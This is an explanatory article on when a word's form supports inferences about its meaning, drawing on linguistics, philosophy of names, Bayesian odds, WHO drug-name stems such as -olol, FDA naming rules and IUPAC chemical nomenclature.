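# Inferring meaning from a word's form: when it is sound reasoning and when it is a shortcut

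## What it means to infer meaning from a word's form

Form-based inference means concluding something about a thing from the shape or parts of its name, without other knowledge of the thing. For example, a reader who has noticed that drugs ending in -olol tend to be beta blockers (medicines that slow the heart by blocking receptors for adrenaline) will guess that *landiolol* is one too, even if they have never seen the word before. People and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make similar guesses about chemicals, animals, diseases and variables in computer code. How much confidence a guess deserves depends on how the name got its parts, which varies greatly between kinds of names.

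The guess is right for landiolol. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug on 22 November 2024, and its *Drug Trials Snapshots* entry lists it as a beta-adrenergic blocker for the short-term slowing of certain fast heart rhythms in adults. The ending of the name supports little beyond the drug's class. Many people know beta blockers as daily tablets, but staff give landiolol as a continuous intravenous infusion while monitoring the patient. *An Overview of the Pharmacokinetics and Pharmacodynamics of Landiolol* adds that the drug has a half-life of around four minutes, that it acts selectively on β1 receptors, and that Japan approved it first, for rhythm disturbances during surgery. A careful reader would infer only that landiolol is probably a beta blocker, if this is a real generic name, and would look up the rest before giving anyone the drug.

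The method fails for Rapiblyk, a brand name for landiolol, because the name lacks the ending "-olol".

### Arbitrary signs

According to the best-known view in linguistics, guessing a word's meaning from its form should generally fail. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure argued in *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), which his students and colleagues compiled from his lectures after his death, that the bond between a word's sound and the concept it stands for is arbitrary. He meant that the two have no natural connection. Nothing in the idea of a sister leads to the sounds of the French *sœur*, and the same animal is called *bœuf* in French and *Ochs* in German. Speakers still cannot choose words as they please, because no individual can change a word once a community has settled on it.

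Words that imitate noises are possible counterexamples, but Saussure replied that there are few of them and that even these are partly conventional. Dogs, for example, go *bow-wow* in English and *ouaoua* in French. Other words resemble noises only by accident. The French *glas*, a death knell, may sound like tolling to some people, but it comes from the Latin *classicum*, the sound of a trumpet.

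A person can still infer something about an unfamiliar word from its form if the word has recognisable parts. Later in the *Course*, Saussure called such words "relatively motivated". French *vingt* (twenty) is wholly arbitrary, but *dix-neuf* (nineteen) is less so, because anyone who knows *dix* (ten) and *neuf* (nine) can work it out. *Poirier* (pear tree) contains *poire* (pear) and shares its ending with *cerisier* (cherry tree) and *pommier* (apple tree), whereas *chêne* (oak) has no such parts. A word is more motivated the more easily a speaker can split it and the more obvious the meanings of its parts are. The meaning of *-ier* in the names of fruit trees is clear, but the *-as* in *coutelas* (cutlass) and *canevas* (canvas) gives only a vague feeling that it marks a noun.

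Saussure set limits on relative motivation. The pieces of a word are themselves arbitrary, and the meaning of the whole is never just the sum of the pieces. Sound change can also make the pieces unrecognizable. A Roman could see *in-* ("not") and *amicus* ("friend") in *inimicus*, but a French speaker sees no such pieces in *ennemi*. The reader of *landiolol* relies on relative motivation in this sense. The syllables *-olol* help because the names of other beta blockers share them, not because they resemble a slower heartbeat.

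More than two thousand years earlier, Plato's *Cratylus* (1926 translation) had presented the underlying dispute. Hermogenes holds that a name is correct if people agree on it, and Cratylus holds that it must fit its bearer by nature. Socrates, judging between them, first argues that names fit by nature. He says compound names can describe their bearers, as *Astyanax*, "lord of the town", describes a king, and simple names can imitate things through the movements of the mouth. He then considers *sklērotēs*, the Greek word for hardness, whose *r* suits hard things by his own scheme but whose *l* suits soft ones. Greeks understand the word anyway, so custom must at least partly determine what words mean.

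Scholars have never agreed on which view Plato holds. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato’s Cratylus* sorts them into those who think he sides with convention, those who think he keeps a refined version of the natural theory, and those who think he accepts natural correctness but drops the idea that names must describe or imitate what they name. A person can guess at an unfamiliar word without settling this question, because a word part can be just as dependable when its meaning comes from convention as when it comes from resemblance.

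### Proper names

Names of individuals raise a different difficulty, because their parts may have a clear meaning that was never intended as a description. The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic*, in a passage that Logic Museum's *Mill on Connotation* reprints. A word such as *white* applies to snow and paper because they share an attribute, and anyone who uses the word implies that attribute. A proper name only marks its bearer. People may well have called a town Dartmouth because it lies at the mouth of the river Dart, but if sand choked the river mouth or an earthquake moved the river away, the town could keep its name without anyone misusing it. "The name, once given, is independent of the reason," Mill wrote. He compared a proper name to the chalk mark that a robber in the *Arabian Nights* puts on a house to find it again. The robber can recognize the house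 by the mark, but a passer-by learns nothing about the house from it.

The philosopher Saul Kripke discussed the example of Dartmouth in lectures at Princeton in 1970, published as *Naming and Necessity*. He granted that the name may suggest to some people that the town lies at the mouth of the Dart, though it had never suggested this to him. But he argued that someone who denied that the town lies there would not be contradicting himself. He also noted that the Holy Roman Empire was neither holy, nor Roman, nor an empire.

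Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell disagreed with Mill, holding that a proper name is a disguised description. Kripke thought their reasons were powerful but argued that the view is false. Their descriptions, however, come from what speakers know about the person or thing named. On their account, "Napoleon" might stand for "the emperor of the French who was defeated at Waterloo", which nobody could work out from the syllables of *Napoleon*. So even if Frege and Russell were right, someone who didn't know a name would be no better able to infer its meaning from its form.

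Part of a name can be good evidence for a fact without that fact being part of the name's meaning. Someone guessing where an English town called Dartmouth is would do well to guess the mouth of the Dart, just as Exmouth is at the mouth of the Exe. The guess can be wrong, since people copy names and rivers move. Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, was named after an earl. Mill and Kripke give a reason not to treat such a guess as a deduction, but they give no reason to avoid making it.

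### The name as a report

A naming rule is a published convention that specifies which word parts a name must contain if the thing has certain properties. Such a rule makes inferring meaning from a word's form much more reliable, for a reason Mill gave in *A System of Logic*. Ordinary words pick up their connotation from the circumstances in which people habitually use them, and that connotation keeps shifting, while a technical term has from the start the connotation its inventor gives it. The ending -olol is technical in this sense, since it is one of the official stems that generic drugs of the same class share.

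When a naming rule applies, someone has to examine a thing, such as a drug, judge whether it has the property, and include or omit the required part of the name accordingly. The name therefore reflects that person's judgement. Thomas Hobbes made a similar point about words in general. According to Mill's *Of Names*, Hobbes thought that someone who hears the word *stone* learns only that the speaker is thinking of a stone. Mill objected that speakers use names to inform people about things, and not just about their own ideas. Both points hold for a name given under a rule, because the reader learns what the assigner believed, and learns about the drug itself to the extent that the assigner was right.

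Socrates argues this against Cratylus in the last part of the dialogue. Cratylus has claimed that whoever knows the names knows the things. Socrates answers that the first name-giver named things according to his own conception of them, so if that conception was wrong, everyone who follows the names will be wrong too. Cratylus objects that the names all fit together, which they could hardly do if the name-giver had missed the truth. Socrates replies that a name-giver who erred at the start and then made every later name fit the error would produce the same consistency, just as a small mistake early in a geometrical proof spoils everything after it even though the steps agree. He also rejects settling the matter by what most names suggest, asking whether "we are to count names like votes". Socrates adds that the first name-giver must have learned about things without names, because there were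 none yet, so others must be able to do so too.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, commentators who disagree about the rest of the dialogue agree that a reader who infers the nature of things from their names learns the opinions of whoever named them. A tidy system of names is therefore weak evidence that the names describe things correctly.

A name is therefore about as reliable as the person or body that assigned it, for the same reasons that make any witness more or less credible. The assigner has to know the facts, so a chemist who names a compound after working out its structure is a better source than one who names it on a hunch. Incentives matter too. FDA's *Multidisciplinary Review* (2026) of landiolol in children lists *landiolol hydrochloride* as the established name and *Rapiblyk* as a "proposed" proprietary one. A company that picks a brand name has a product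 to sell, so there is little reason to read the name as a disinterested description. It also matters whether names are corrected. Mill's town keeps its name after the river has moved, and where assigners never revise their names, a reader learns what somebody believed when the name was assigned, possibly long ago.

### How far a name should move a reader

Bayes' rule turns "worth about as much as" into arithmetic. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of a claim divided by the probability that the claim is false. Write M for "the thing belongs to the class" and E for "its name has the ending". In the odds form that Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, the rule is:

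$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(\text{not } M \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid \text{not } M)}$$

P(M) is the prior, the probability a reader gives to membership before seeing the ending. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the ending appears on members of the class than on everything else.

Two of these quantities are easy to confuse. *Coverage*, P(E | M), is the share of things with the property whose names contain the part that signals it. Doctors call this the sensitivity of a test. *Predictive value*, P(M | E), is the share of names containing that part whose bearers have the property. The two can differ widely. In the encyclopedia's example, people aged 75 or over made up about 57% of the Americans who died in 2000, but only about 8% of Americans of that age died that year. If old age were a word ending and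 death the property, the ending would have a coverage of about 57% and a predictive value of about 8%.

Now suppose that a class holds 2% of all names, and that 95% of its members carry the ending. The prior odds are 2 to 98. If 0.1% of the other names carry the ending too, the likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 0.1, or 950, and the odds after seeing the ending come to about 19 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If 2% of the other names carry it, the ratio drops to 47.5 and the probability to about 49%. Counting names makes the reason visible:

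| Out of 100,000 names | Ending on 0.1% of other names | Ending on 2% of other names |
|---|---|---|
| Members with the ending | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Other names with the ending | 98 | 1,960 |
| Coverage | 95% | 95% |
| Predictive value | 95.1% | 49.2% |

Coverage is the same in both columns, and members of the class follow the rule equally well. The whole difference comes from outsiders whose names happen to have the ending. Outsiders are so much more numerous that a small rate of stray endings among them produces as many names as the entire class. For the ending to be a reliable sign of membership, the rule must therefore keep outsiders from using it as well as require members to use it.

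The 49% is still strong evidence in one sense, since it is almost 25 times the prior. It would help a pharmacist sort unknown names, but it would be a poor basis for deciding what to give a patient.

Coverage matters most when the ending is absent. With coverage at 95% and few strays, a name without the ending has only about a 0.1% chance of belonging to the class, so the reader can more or less rule out membership. If only 10% of members carried the ending, its absence would barely lower the probability, from 2% to about 1.8%. A reader who met *Rapiblyk* and concluded "no -olol, so not a beta blocker" would be wrongly assuming that brand names carry the ending as often as generic names do.

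### When better evidence arrives

A reader usually sees a thing's name before any other evidence about it. Direct evidence about the thing then *screens off* the name, meaning that the name adds nothing further to the reader's estimate. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains the idea with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

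Yudkowsky's subject is expert opinion, and an assigned name is a piece of expert opinion. What a drug does in the body affects its name only through the evidence the assigner looked at. A pharmacologist who has all of that evidence and can follow it therefore learns nothing more about the drug's effects from the name's ending, but someone who knows only the ending still has good reason to ask for the evidence.

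Both conditions are hard to meet, though. Yudkowsky concedes that one can never eliminate authority entirely, since good experts are more likely to know of counterevidence that nobody has mentioned. One odd laboratory result against an official drug name may well be wrong, and a reader who dropped the name at once would also be making a mistake. How quickly the reader should stop relying on the name depends on how much of the assigner's evidence the new evidence replaces.

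### Four questions to ask of any name

These considerations come down to four questions, which apply to a drug, a beetle or a variable in a program alike.

1. Does a rule tie the form to the meaning? Without one, the reader has only whatever regularity usage has left behind, and some of it is as vague as the French *-as*.
2. Who enforces the rule? Somebody has to keep the ending off outsiders as well as on members, and has to know enough to tell them apart.
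3. Which property does the rule cover? For landiolol it covers the class of drug. It does not cover the half-life or the way of giving it.
4. Does the reasoner give way to better evidence? Someone can draw a perfectly good first conclusion from a name and then cling to it for too long.

Evaluators of language models have mostly looked at the reasoner, and they use *shortcut* to mean reliance on a cue that gives right answers on some data but not in other cases where the ability is meant to hold. *What's in a Name?* (2026) applies the word to drug endings. Its experiments gave ten models made-up drug names with real endings, and the models favoured the definition that fits the ending, although "non-existent drug" was among the choices. Nobody assigned these names to actual drugs, so the endings do not reflect anyone's judgement about a drug. But a reader who has not memorised the list of real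 drugs cannot tell this from the name, and would have the same grounds for a guess on first seeing the name of a real drug such as *landiolol*.

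## Generic drug names and their official endings

The ending -olol belongs to a worldwide system for naming drugs, run by the World Health Organization (WHO). A new drug substance can receive an international nonproprietary name (INN), which identifies only that substance. Anyone may use an INN, whereas a brand name such as Rapiblyk belongs to a company. According to WHO's *Health products policy and standards*, the World Health Assembly created the system in 1950, and the first list of names came out in 1953. WHO has published more than 8,000 names since then.

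An international nonproprietary name typically combines a stem shared by drugs of one class with a distinctive part that belongs to a single drug. In *landiolol*, the stem is *-olol* and the distinctive part is *landi-*. Most stems come at the end of the name, but some come at the start, such as *cef-* in the antibiotic *cefalexin*, and a few can appear anywhere.

### How a drug gets its name

The company that developed a substance applies to WHO, directly or through a national naming body, and suggests names. WHO staff check whether the suggestions follow the general rules and whether any is too similar to an existing generic name or trademark. They then send the suggestions and their notes to a panel of experts, who must agree on one name.

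WHO's "stem book", *The use of stems in the selection of International Nonproprietary Names (INN)* (2013), sets out the main rules. A name should look and sound distinctive, not be inconveniently long, and include the stem of the drug's class whenever possible. To suit speakers of many languages, WHO's experts avoid the letters *h* and *k* and write *f* for *ph*, so amphetamine is officially *amfetamine*. They also avoid names that suggest a part of the body, a disease or a treatment. The stem *-olol* therefore indicates which type of receptor a drug blocks, but not that doctors use such drugs for the heart.

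WHO next publishes the experts' choice as a *proposed* INN. Anyone, such as the owner of a similar trademark, then has four months to comment or object. WHO will not finalise the name while a formal objection stands. It either persuades the objector to withdraw or reconsiders the name. In the meantime, it asks people not to use the name because it could still change. If nobody objects, the name becomes a *recommended* INN, which WHO does not normally alter.

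Most requests for a generic name succeed. WHO's *INN 79th Executive Summary* (2025) reports on a meeting where experts discussed 281 requests and chose 263 names. They rejected ten requests that did not meet the criteria and postponed six. Only four of the items they considered were objections.

WHO first publishes a possible new stem as a *pre-stem*, "in order to collect possible issues" (*Pre-stems*, 2025). At the 79th meeting, the experts adopted four new stems or sub-stems and added ten endings to the pre-stem list. An earlier version of the list, WHO's *Pre-stems* (2024), included -glipron, the ending of the weight-loss drug orforglipron, and -rexton, for drugs that activate the receptors for orexin, a brain chemical that keeps people awake. The American Medical Association (2025), which helps choose generic names for the United States, adopted a slightly longer form of -rexton, -orexton,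 on 5 December 2025. Readers can already use a pre-stem as a clue, but the experts may still change or drop it.

WHO does not test the drug at any point in this process, and the experts rely on what the applicant tells them. In its 2017 list of proposed names, WHO warned that the notes on each drug's action and use rested "largely on information supplied by the manufacturer", and that it was in no position to uphold them. This information is sometimes wrong. For example, the stem -parib marks drugs that block PARP, an enzyme that cells use to repair their DNA, and WHO gave it to the experimental cancer drug iniparib. Laboratory studies published in 2012 found that iniparib hardly blocks PARP, but the drug kept its name, and the 2013 stem book still lists it among the PARP inhibitors. A reader who infers from the name that iniparib blocks PARP is relying on what its developers believed when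 they applied.

Such cases seem to be rare, probably because the stems mostly indicate a drug's chemical structure or its target in the body. Other laboratories can check both, and a company gains little by misreporting them. The stems don't indicate whether a drug helps patients, which is much harder to establish.

### Keeping the endings off other products

An ending reliably indicates a drug's class only if someone keeps it off drugs outside that class. WHO can do this for the names it chooses, but it does not choose brand names.

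When a drug's patent expires, several companies can sell it, and by 1991 many of them were applying for trademarks built from its generic name, including the stem. A WHO expert committee complained that this practice turned public property into private property, made it harder to name later drugs of the same class, and would eventually endanger patients by causing confusion. The law also favoured the companies, because a manufacturer could contest a proposed international nonproprietary name (INN) that merely resembled its trademark, while a trademark application failed only if the mark was identical to an INN.

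In resolution WHA46.19, adopted in 1993, the World Health Assembly asked member states to discourage trademarks derived from INNs, "and particularly names including established stems". It also encouraged companies that market off-patent drugs to use the generic name together with their company name. WHO includes a reminder of the resolution when it sends governments its lists of new names. It also asks companies to avoid fragments that are likely to become stems, such as *-feron* from interferon.

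The resolution is a request, however, and each country's trademark office decides whether to register a trademark containing a stem. If a company registered a painkiller under a brand name ending in -olol, every beta blocker would still have the correct generic name, but the ending would be a less reliable clue for someone reading a label at home. The reliability figures below therefore apply only to generic names.

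### How often the endings are right

The stem book makes it possible to measure reliability. Under each stem, WHO sorts names into three groups:

- (a) names that have the stem and fit its definition;
- (b) names that have the stem but do not fit the definition;
- (c) drugs of the same class whose names lack the stem.

Predictive value is a/(a+b), and coverage is a/(a+c). WHO notes that group (c) is not exhaustive, so the real coverage may be lower than the calculated figure. The counts below come from the 2013 edition.

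| Stem | Class | (a) | (b) | (c) | Predictive value | Coverage, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -olol | beta blockers | 97 | 1 | none listed | 99% | – |
| -pril | ACE inhibitors, for high blood pressure | 28 | 0 | none listed | 100% | – |
| -orex | appetite suppressants | 23 | 3 | 25 | 88% | 48% |
| -pamide | one chemical family of diuretics | 7 | 2 | 6 | 78% | 54% |
| -crinat | diuretics related to etacrynic acid | 2 | 0 | 4 | 100% | 33% |
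| -ox | antacids containing aluminium | 2 | 24 | none listed | 8% | – |

The ending -olol is about as reliable as a sign of this kind can be. The 97 beta blockers include two names that WHO later replaced and one, nipradilol, that no longer quite has the ending, but the figure is still 99% without them. This is especially impressive because so few drugs are beta blockers. WHO mentions that 638 names, or about 7.3% of the total, end in -one, which implies a total of around 8,700, so the 97 beta blockers are only about 1% of all names. Seeing the ending raises the probability that a drug is a beta blocker from about 1% to 99%, because only one of the roughly 8,600 other names has it.

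The one -olol drug that is not a beta blocker is stanozolol, an anabolic steroid. WHO numbers its lists of names in order, and stanozolol appeared in list 18. Of the 97 beta blockers, only propranolol, in list 15, came earlier, so there was hardly a pattern when stanozolol was named. The two exceptions to -pamide, the diabetes drug chlorpropamide and the stomach drug isopropamide iodide, are also early. Both date from list 8, and the first diuretic that fits the ending came in list 13. Exceptions like these predate the rule, and WHO does not rename old drugs to make them fit.

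### Reading the longest ending

The 8% for -ox comes mostly from reading too little of the name, rather than from a failure of the system. Fifteen of the 24 exceptions have a longer ending with its own definition. Seven end in -dox, for a family of antibacterials, five in -xanox, for anti-allergy drugs, and three in -pirox, for antifungals such as ciclopirox. The two antacids, glucalox and sucralox, also share a longer ending, -alox, which none of the exceptions has.

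Of the nine remaining exceptions, one, xanoxic acid, doesn't end in -ox at all. Two others have a helpful stem at the front: *cef-* marks cefminox as an antibiotic, and *nifur-* marks nifurtimox as a member of a particular chemical family. The rest include an antipsychotic (bifeprunox), an insecticide (etofenprox) and a drug that binds metals so the body can get rid of them (deferasirox), but you can't tell any of this from their last letters.

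A reader should therefore match a name against the longest ending that WHO has registered, ignoring *-ox* if *-pirox* matches. If nothing longer than *-ox* matches, the reader is better off drawing no conclusion.

The mistake is easier to make with -prazole, because the drugs are so common. The stem book lists 21 names in -prazole for drugs against stomach ulcers, such as omeprazole, and nine in -piprazole for drugs that act on the mind, such as the antipsychotic aripiprazole. Someone who knows only the shorter ending will be right about 21 of the 30 names (70%), while someone who knows both will be right about all of them. WHO discourages further use of -piprazole because of the clash, so it evidently doesn't expect every reader to know both endings.

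Stems that can occur anywhere in a name are less reliable. WHO's *Addendum to The use of stems in the selection of International Nonproprietary* (2018) introduced *-apt-* for aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a target. It listed six names that fit and 26 that happen to contain the same letters, including the blood-pressure drug captopril and the antibiotic daptomycin, so only 19% of the listed names are aptamers. Longer or more specific stems again identify many of the exceptions: nine end in *-vaptan*, captopril in *-pril* and daptomycin in *-mycin*. But three letters in the middle of a name are a poor clue on their own, however carefully WHO assigns them.

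### Appetite and sleep

A stem's reliability figure can depend heavily on how names are counted, as -orex shows. The stem marks appetite suppressants, and the 2013 stem book counted three names as exceptions: almorexant, filorexant and suvorexant. Suvorexant is a sleeping pill that blocks orexin receptors. Its name resembles the stem because both *anorexic* and *orexin* go back to the Greek word for appetite. The discoverers of orexin chose the name because the substance made rats eat more, and its role in wakefulness became clear only later. A reader can therefore correctly recognise the Greek root in *suvorexant* and still mistake the drug for an appetite suppressant.

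In 2018 WHO made -orexant a separate stem for drugs that block orexin receptors and listed six names under it. Suvorexant had been an exception to the -orex rule and now fit the -orexant rule, although neither the drug nor its name had changed. With the three names moved, -orex would have 23 fitting names and no exceptions.

The newer ending -orexton makes it even more important to read a drug's name to the end. Drugs ending in -orexant block the orexin receptors and help people sleep, while drugs ending in -orexton, such as oveporexton, activate the same receptors and should keep people awake. The two endings share their first four letters, and a patient given the wrong one would experience the opposite of the intended effect.

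### Members without the ending

Coverage is often much lower than predictive value. Both names in -crinat fit the definition, but four other drugs in the group lack the ending, including etacrynic acid, the drug after which WHO defined the group. This makes sense because a stem usually comes from the name of an existing, successful drug, and later drugs take part of that name, sometimes with a new spelling. At least 25 drugs in the -orex group lack the stem, more than have it. Many of those without it are amphetamines with older names.

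Some well-known drugs have no INN. WHO does not assign INNs to substances long used in medicine under an established name, such as morphine and codeine, or to herbal products or mixtures.

Some beta blockers lack the -olol ending, though the table does not show them because WHO lists no group (c) for -olol. Under the same heading, WHO lists twelve related names in -alol, including the beta blockers sotalol and labetalol. Carvedilol, which doctors prescribe for heart failure, also blocks beta receptors, but WHO lists it with the vasodilators under -dilol. The ending -olol is therefore very strong evidence that a drug is a beta blocker, but its absence is weaker evidence that a drug is not one. A nurse who needs to know whether a patient takes a beta blocker cannot just scan the medication list for names in -olol.

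### What the counts leave out

Every name counts equally in these figures, no matter how many people take the drug. Metoprolol, which millions of people take, counts as much as ancarolol, which few doctors will have heard of. Many of the listed substances never reached the market.

Weighting the names by use could move a figure in either direction. It would hardly affect -olol, because its only exception is a steroid that doctors seldom prescribe. In a psychiatric hospital, where aripiprazole is very common, it would probably lower the 70% for someone who reads only -prazole in the names of ulcer drugs and antipsychotics. The original 88% for -orex may be the most misleading figure, because a drug sold today with *orex* in its generic name may well be a sleeping pill. Regulators have forced several of the appetite suppressants off the market, including aminorex and benfluorex, while the sleeping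 pill suvorexant is still on sale.

The figures also reflect a single point in time. WHO published a new edition of the stem book in 2024, and WHO's *INN Stem Book Addendum 202602-2024* (2026) has since extended it. The newer stems and names will have changed some of the counts, especially for fast-growing groups such as cancer drugs. The percentages for the strongest stems in the table are unlikely to change much, though. It would take about ten new exceptions to bring -olol down to 90%, and WHO now checks every proposed name against the list of stems.

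### How the endings change

The best-known recent change concerns antibodies, proteins that bind to a precise target in the body. Under the scheme in the 2013 stem book, their names ended in *-mab*, for "monoclonal antibody". In the breast cancer drug trastuzumab, the letters before that ending are *-tu-*, for tumour, and *-zu-*, for "humanized", meaning that developers altered an animal antibody to resemble a human one. A reader who knew the scheme could tell the drug's general purpose and origin from its name, which is more than most stems offer.

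But the class grew so large that distinctive new names became hard to find. In 2021 WHO stopped giving -mab to new antibodies and divided them into four groups. It now uses -tug for unmodified antibodies, -bart for those with an engineered change to the main structure, -mig for those that bind to more than one target, and -ment for fragments. Antibodies that already had a name kept it, so hospitals will stock drugs ending in -mab for decades.

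After the reform, a drug whose name ends in -mab is still an antibody, so the ending's predictive value is unchanged. But someone who learned the old scheme would be wrong to conclude that a new drug ending in -tug is not an antibody because it lacks -mab. The ending's coverage will keep falling with every new antibody, even though nobody has misapplied the rule.

WHO sometimes discontinues a stem within a few years. It introduced *-domide* in 2018 for cancer drugs derived from thalidomide, and by December 2025 the American Medical Association recorded that WHO had discontinued it. New drugs of this kind now get names built on *-deg-*, because they work by making cells degrade particular proteins. The stem therefore now reflects what the drugs do instead of their chemical ancestry. Older drugs such as pomalidomide keep their names, so two closely related drugs can have quite different names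 depending on when they were named.

In other cases the names stay the same but the official meaning changes. The same addendum that introduced -domide changed the definition of -ast from drugs against asthma or allergies (2013) to drugs against allergies or inflammation (2018). It also corrected the definition of -glitazar, used for certain diabetes drugs, from drugs that activate one type of receptor to drugs that activate two. WHO now allows *mer-*, which used to mark drugs containing mercury, in any name. The antibiotic meropenem, for example, contains no mercury. A reader with an old list of stems could be badly misled, so the date of the list matters as well as the date of the name.

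### What a stem leaves out

Even a perfectly reliable stem does not show that a regulator has approved the drug. Substances usually get their INNs during development, before anyone knows whether the drugs work. WHO's *INN Recommended List 91* (2024) carries a notice that listing a name does not imply any recommendation to use the substance.

The class doesn't determine the dose either. The stem book lists carfentanil and fentanyl as painkillers of the same family, but carfentanil is about a hundred times as potent, and vets use it to sedate elephants. A reader who correctly inferred the class from the ending but then gave carfentanil at the usual fentanyl dose could kill someone.

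Drugs in the same class can also differ in their side effects and in how they interact with food and other drugs. Drugs whose names end in -vastatin lower cholesterol by blocking the same enzyme, but the body breaks them down differently. Grapefruit juice can raise the amount of simvastatin in the blood to a dangerous level but has little effect on pravastatin. Among the beta blockers, propranolol acts on receptors in the lungs as well as the heart and can set off an asthma attack, while bisoprolol acts mainly on the heart and carries less of that risk.

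Broad stems leave out even more. The stem *vir* means only that a drug acts against viruses. Longer forms narrow this down: -navir marks drugs that block one HIV enzyme, -tegravir drugs that block another, and -asvir drugs against hepatitis C. Someone who knows that *daclatasvir* is an antiviral, but not what -asvir means, cannot tell whether it would be any use against flu. (It wouldn't.)

### When names are too much alike

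Shared endings make drug names harder to tell apart. WHO wants every name to be distinctive in sound and spelling, but it also wants drugs of the same class to have similar names, and these aims conflict. The 97 names that end in -olol can differ only in the letters before that ending. Eight of them begin with *bu-*: bucindolol, bucumolol, bufetolol, bunitrolol, bunolol, bupranolol, butocrolol and butofilolol. Few pharmacies have to stock more than one or two of these, which reduces the risk of confusing them.

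Confusion between drug names is a well-known cause of medical errors. The US Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines, reviewed more than 26,000 reports of such errors from 2003 to 2006 and listed 3,170 pairs of names that look or sound alike. About 1.4% of the reported errors harmed a patient. Because hospitals reported voluntarily, we can't tell from these reports how often mix-ups happen per prescription, and nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

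Brand names get mixed up too, so stems are not the only cause of confusion. In 2015 the FDA warned that doctors and pharmacists were confusing Brintellix, an antidepressant, with Brilinta, which prevents blood clots. By that June it had received 50 reports of errors, though none showed that a patient had taken the wrong drug. The antidepressant's maker renamed it Trintellix the following year. Because the two drugs don't share a class, the similarity between their names created a risk of error with no benefit.

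When two generic names share a stem, a patient given the wrong drug still tends to get one of the right kind. That is some reassurance with two similar beta blockers, but none with certain cancer drugs. Vincristine and vinblastine both come from the periwinkle plant and share the stem *vin-*, but a normal dose of vinblastine would be a lethal overdose of vincristine. To prevent such mix-ups, the FDA recommends printing part of each name in capitals, as in *vinCRIStine* and *vinBLAStine*. The shared stem helps students learn what the drugs have in common, but a nurse needs to see how they differ, and the capitals draw attention to that part of the name.

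### Suffixes without a meaning

The FDA has gone further with biological drugs, which companies make in living cells. When the patent on such a drug expires, competitors can make a very close copy, called a *biosimilar*, but not an identical one. If the original and its copies shared a generic name, doctors might find it hard to trace a side effect to the right manufacturer, and pharmacists might swap products by accident.

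The FDA's guidance of January 2017 therefore called for a hyphen and four lowercase letters after the name, and required the letters to be "devoid of meaning". For example, one biosimilar of the arthritis drug infliximab is named *infliximab-dyyb*. A reader can infer from *-mab* that it is an antibody, but should infer from *-dyyb* only that it is a different product from one with other letters. The FDA had earlier tried a more informative suffix, approving the first American biosimilar in 2015 as *filgrastim-sndz*, whose last letters recall the manufacturer, Sandoz.

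The FDA also gives suffixes to new original biological drugs, such as the haemophilia treatment *emicizumab-kxwh*, so a suffix alone does not show that a drug is a copy.

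## Systematic names of chemical compounds

A full systematic name in chemistry specifies which atoms a molecule contains and how they connect. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) publishes the naming rules, and anyone who has learned them can draw a molecule from its name, even if nobody has ever made it. A reader can usually learn little more than a drug's class from its generic name. Some drug stems also reflect chemical structure, but they only indicate a family.

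### Decoding a name

The solvent 2-methylpropan-2-ol is a convenient example, because its name has only four parts.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| prop | a chain of three carbon atoms, numbered 1 to 3 |
| an | only single bonds between those carbons |
| 2-ol | a hydroxyl group (an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom) on carbon 2 |
| 2-methyl | a branch of one carbon atom, also on carbon 2 |

The name leaves out most of the hydrogen atoms, but the reader can work them out because carbon forms four bonds. Carbon 2 has four neighbours: carbons 1 and 3, the branch and the oxygen. Each of the three outer carbons has only one neighbour, so it must carry three hydrogens. The molecule is therefore (CH₃)₃COH, with four carbons, ten hydrogens and one oxygen.

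Inferring a compound's structure from its systematic name is deduction. The *2-ol* in 2-methylpropan-2-ol means that the hydroxyl group is on carbon 2. There can't be an exception, because a compound with the hydroxyl group on carbon 1 instead is a different substance, 2-methylpropan-1-ol. Inferring from *-olol* that a drug is a beta blocker, by contrast, relies on the ending's track record, however good it is.

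A bottle can still be mislabelled. In 2012 researchers discovered that several suppliers had been selling the wrong compound as the leukaemia drug bosutinib. It had the same atoms as bosutinib, but the groups on one ring were in different positions. A buyer could have correctly worked out bosutinib's structure from its systematic name without knowing that the bottle contained a different compound.

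A reader can deduce only what the name specifies. Butan-2-ol has two mirror-image forms, and a chemist who means a specific one must add *(2R)* or *(2S)* in front. A structure, in turn, can have more than one valid name. (CH₃)₃COH can be called 1,1-dimethylethanol, although the official rules prefer 2-methylpropan-2-ol, which has the longer parent chain.

### Software that reads names

Because the rules are explicit, a computer can follow them. The best-known free program is OPSIN, the Open Parser for Systematic IUPAC Nomenclature, which was developed at the University of Cambridge. According to EMBL-EBI, the European bioinformatics institute that now hosts it, OPSIN's website has more than 14,000 unique visitors a month.

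In *Chemical Name to Structure*, Lowe and colleagues (2011) describe how their program, OPSIN, turns a chemical name into a molecular structure. OPSIN first splits the name into parts, using a grammar that specifies which parts may follow which. It then arranges the parts in a tree and builds the molecule from the tree step by step. Splitting can be the hard part. Hexadecane is a chain of sixteen carbons, so its first part is *hexadec-*. But OPSIN's list of supported names also includes *hexadeuterioacetone*, which starts with the same letters, *hexade*, but has to be split after *hexa-* because it means acetone with six atoms of deuterium (heavy hydrogen).

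On several sets of names, at least 99.8% of the structures that OPSIN produced were correct. For general organic chemistry, it recovered between 98.7% and 99.2% of the structures. However, other software had generated the test names. The figures would probably be lower for names typed by chemists, who sometimes make typing errors or misremember rules.

Depth-First's *Open Source Name To Structure Conversion of IUPAC Nomenclature* (2010) reports that an earlier version of OPSIN handled fused rings, which share a bond, poorly when they contained atoms other than carbon. Such rings are common in drug patents. The article also reports that a newer version got an impressive number of examples from IUPAC's own rules right.

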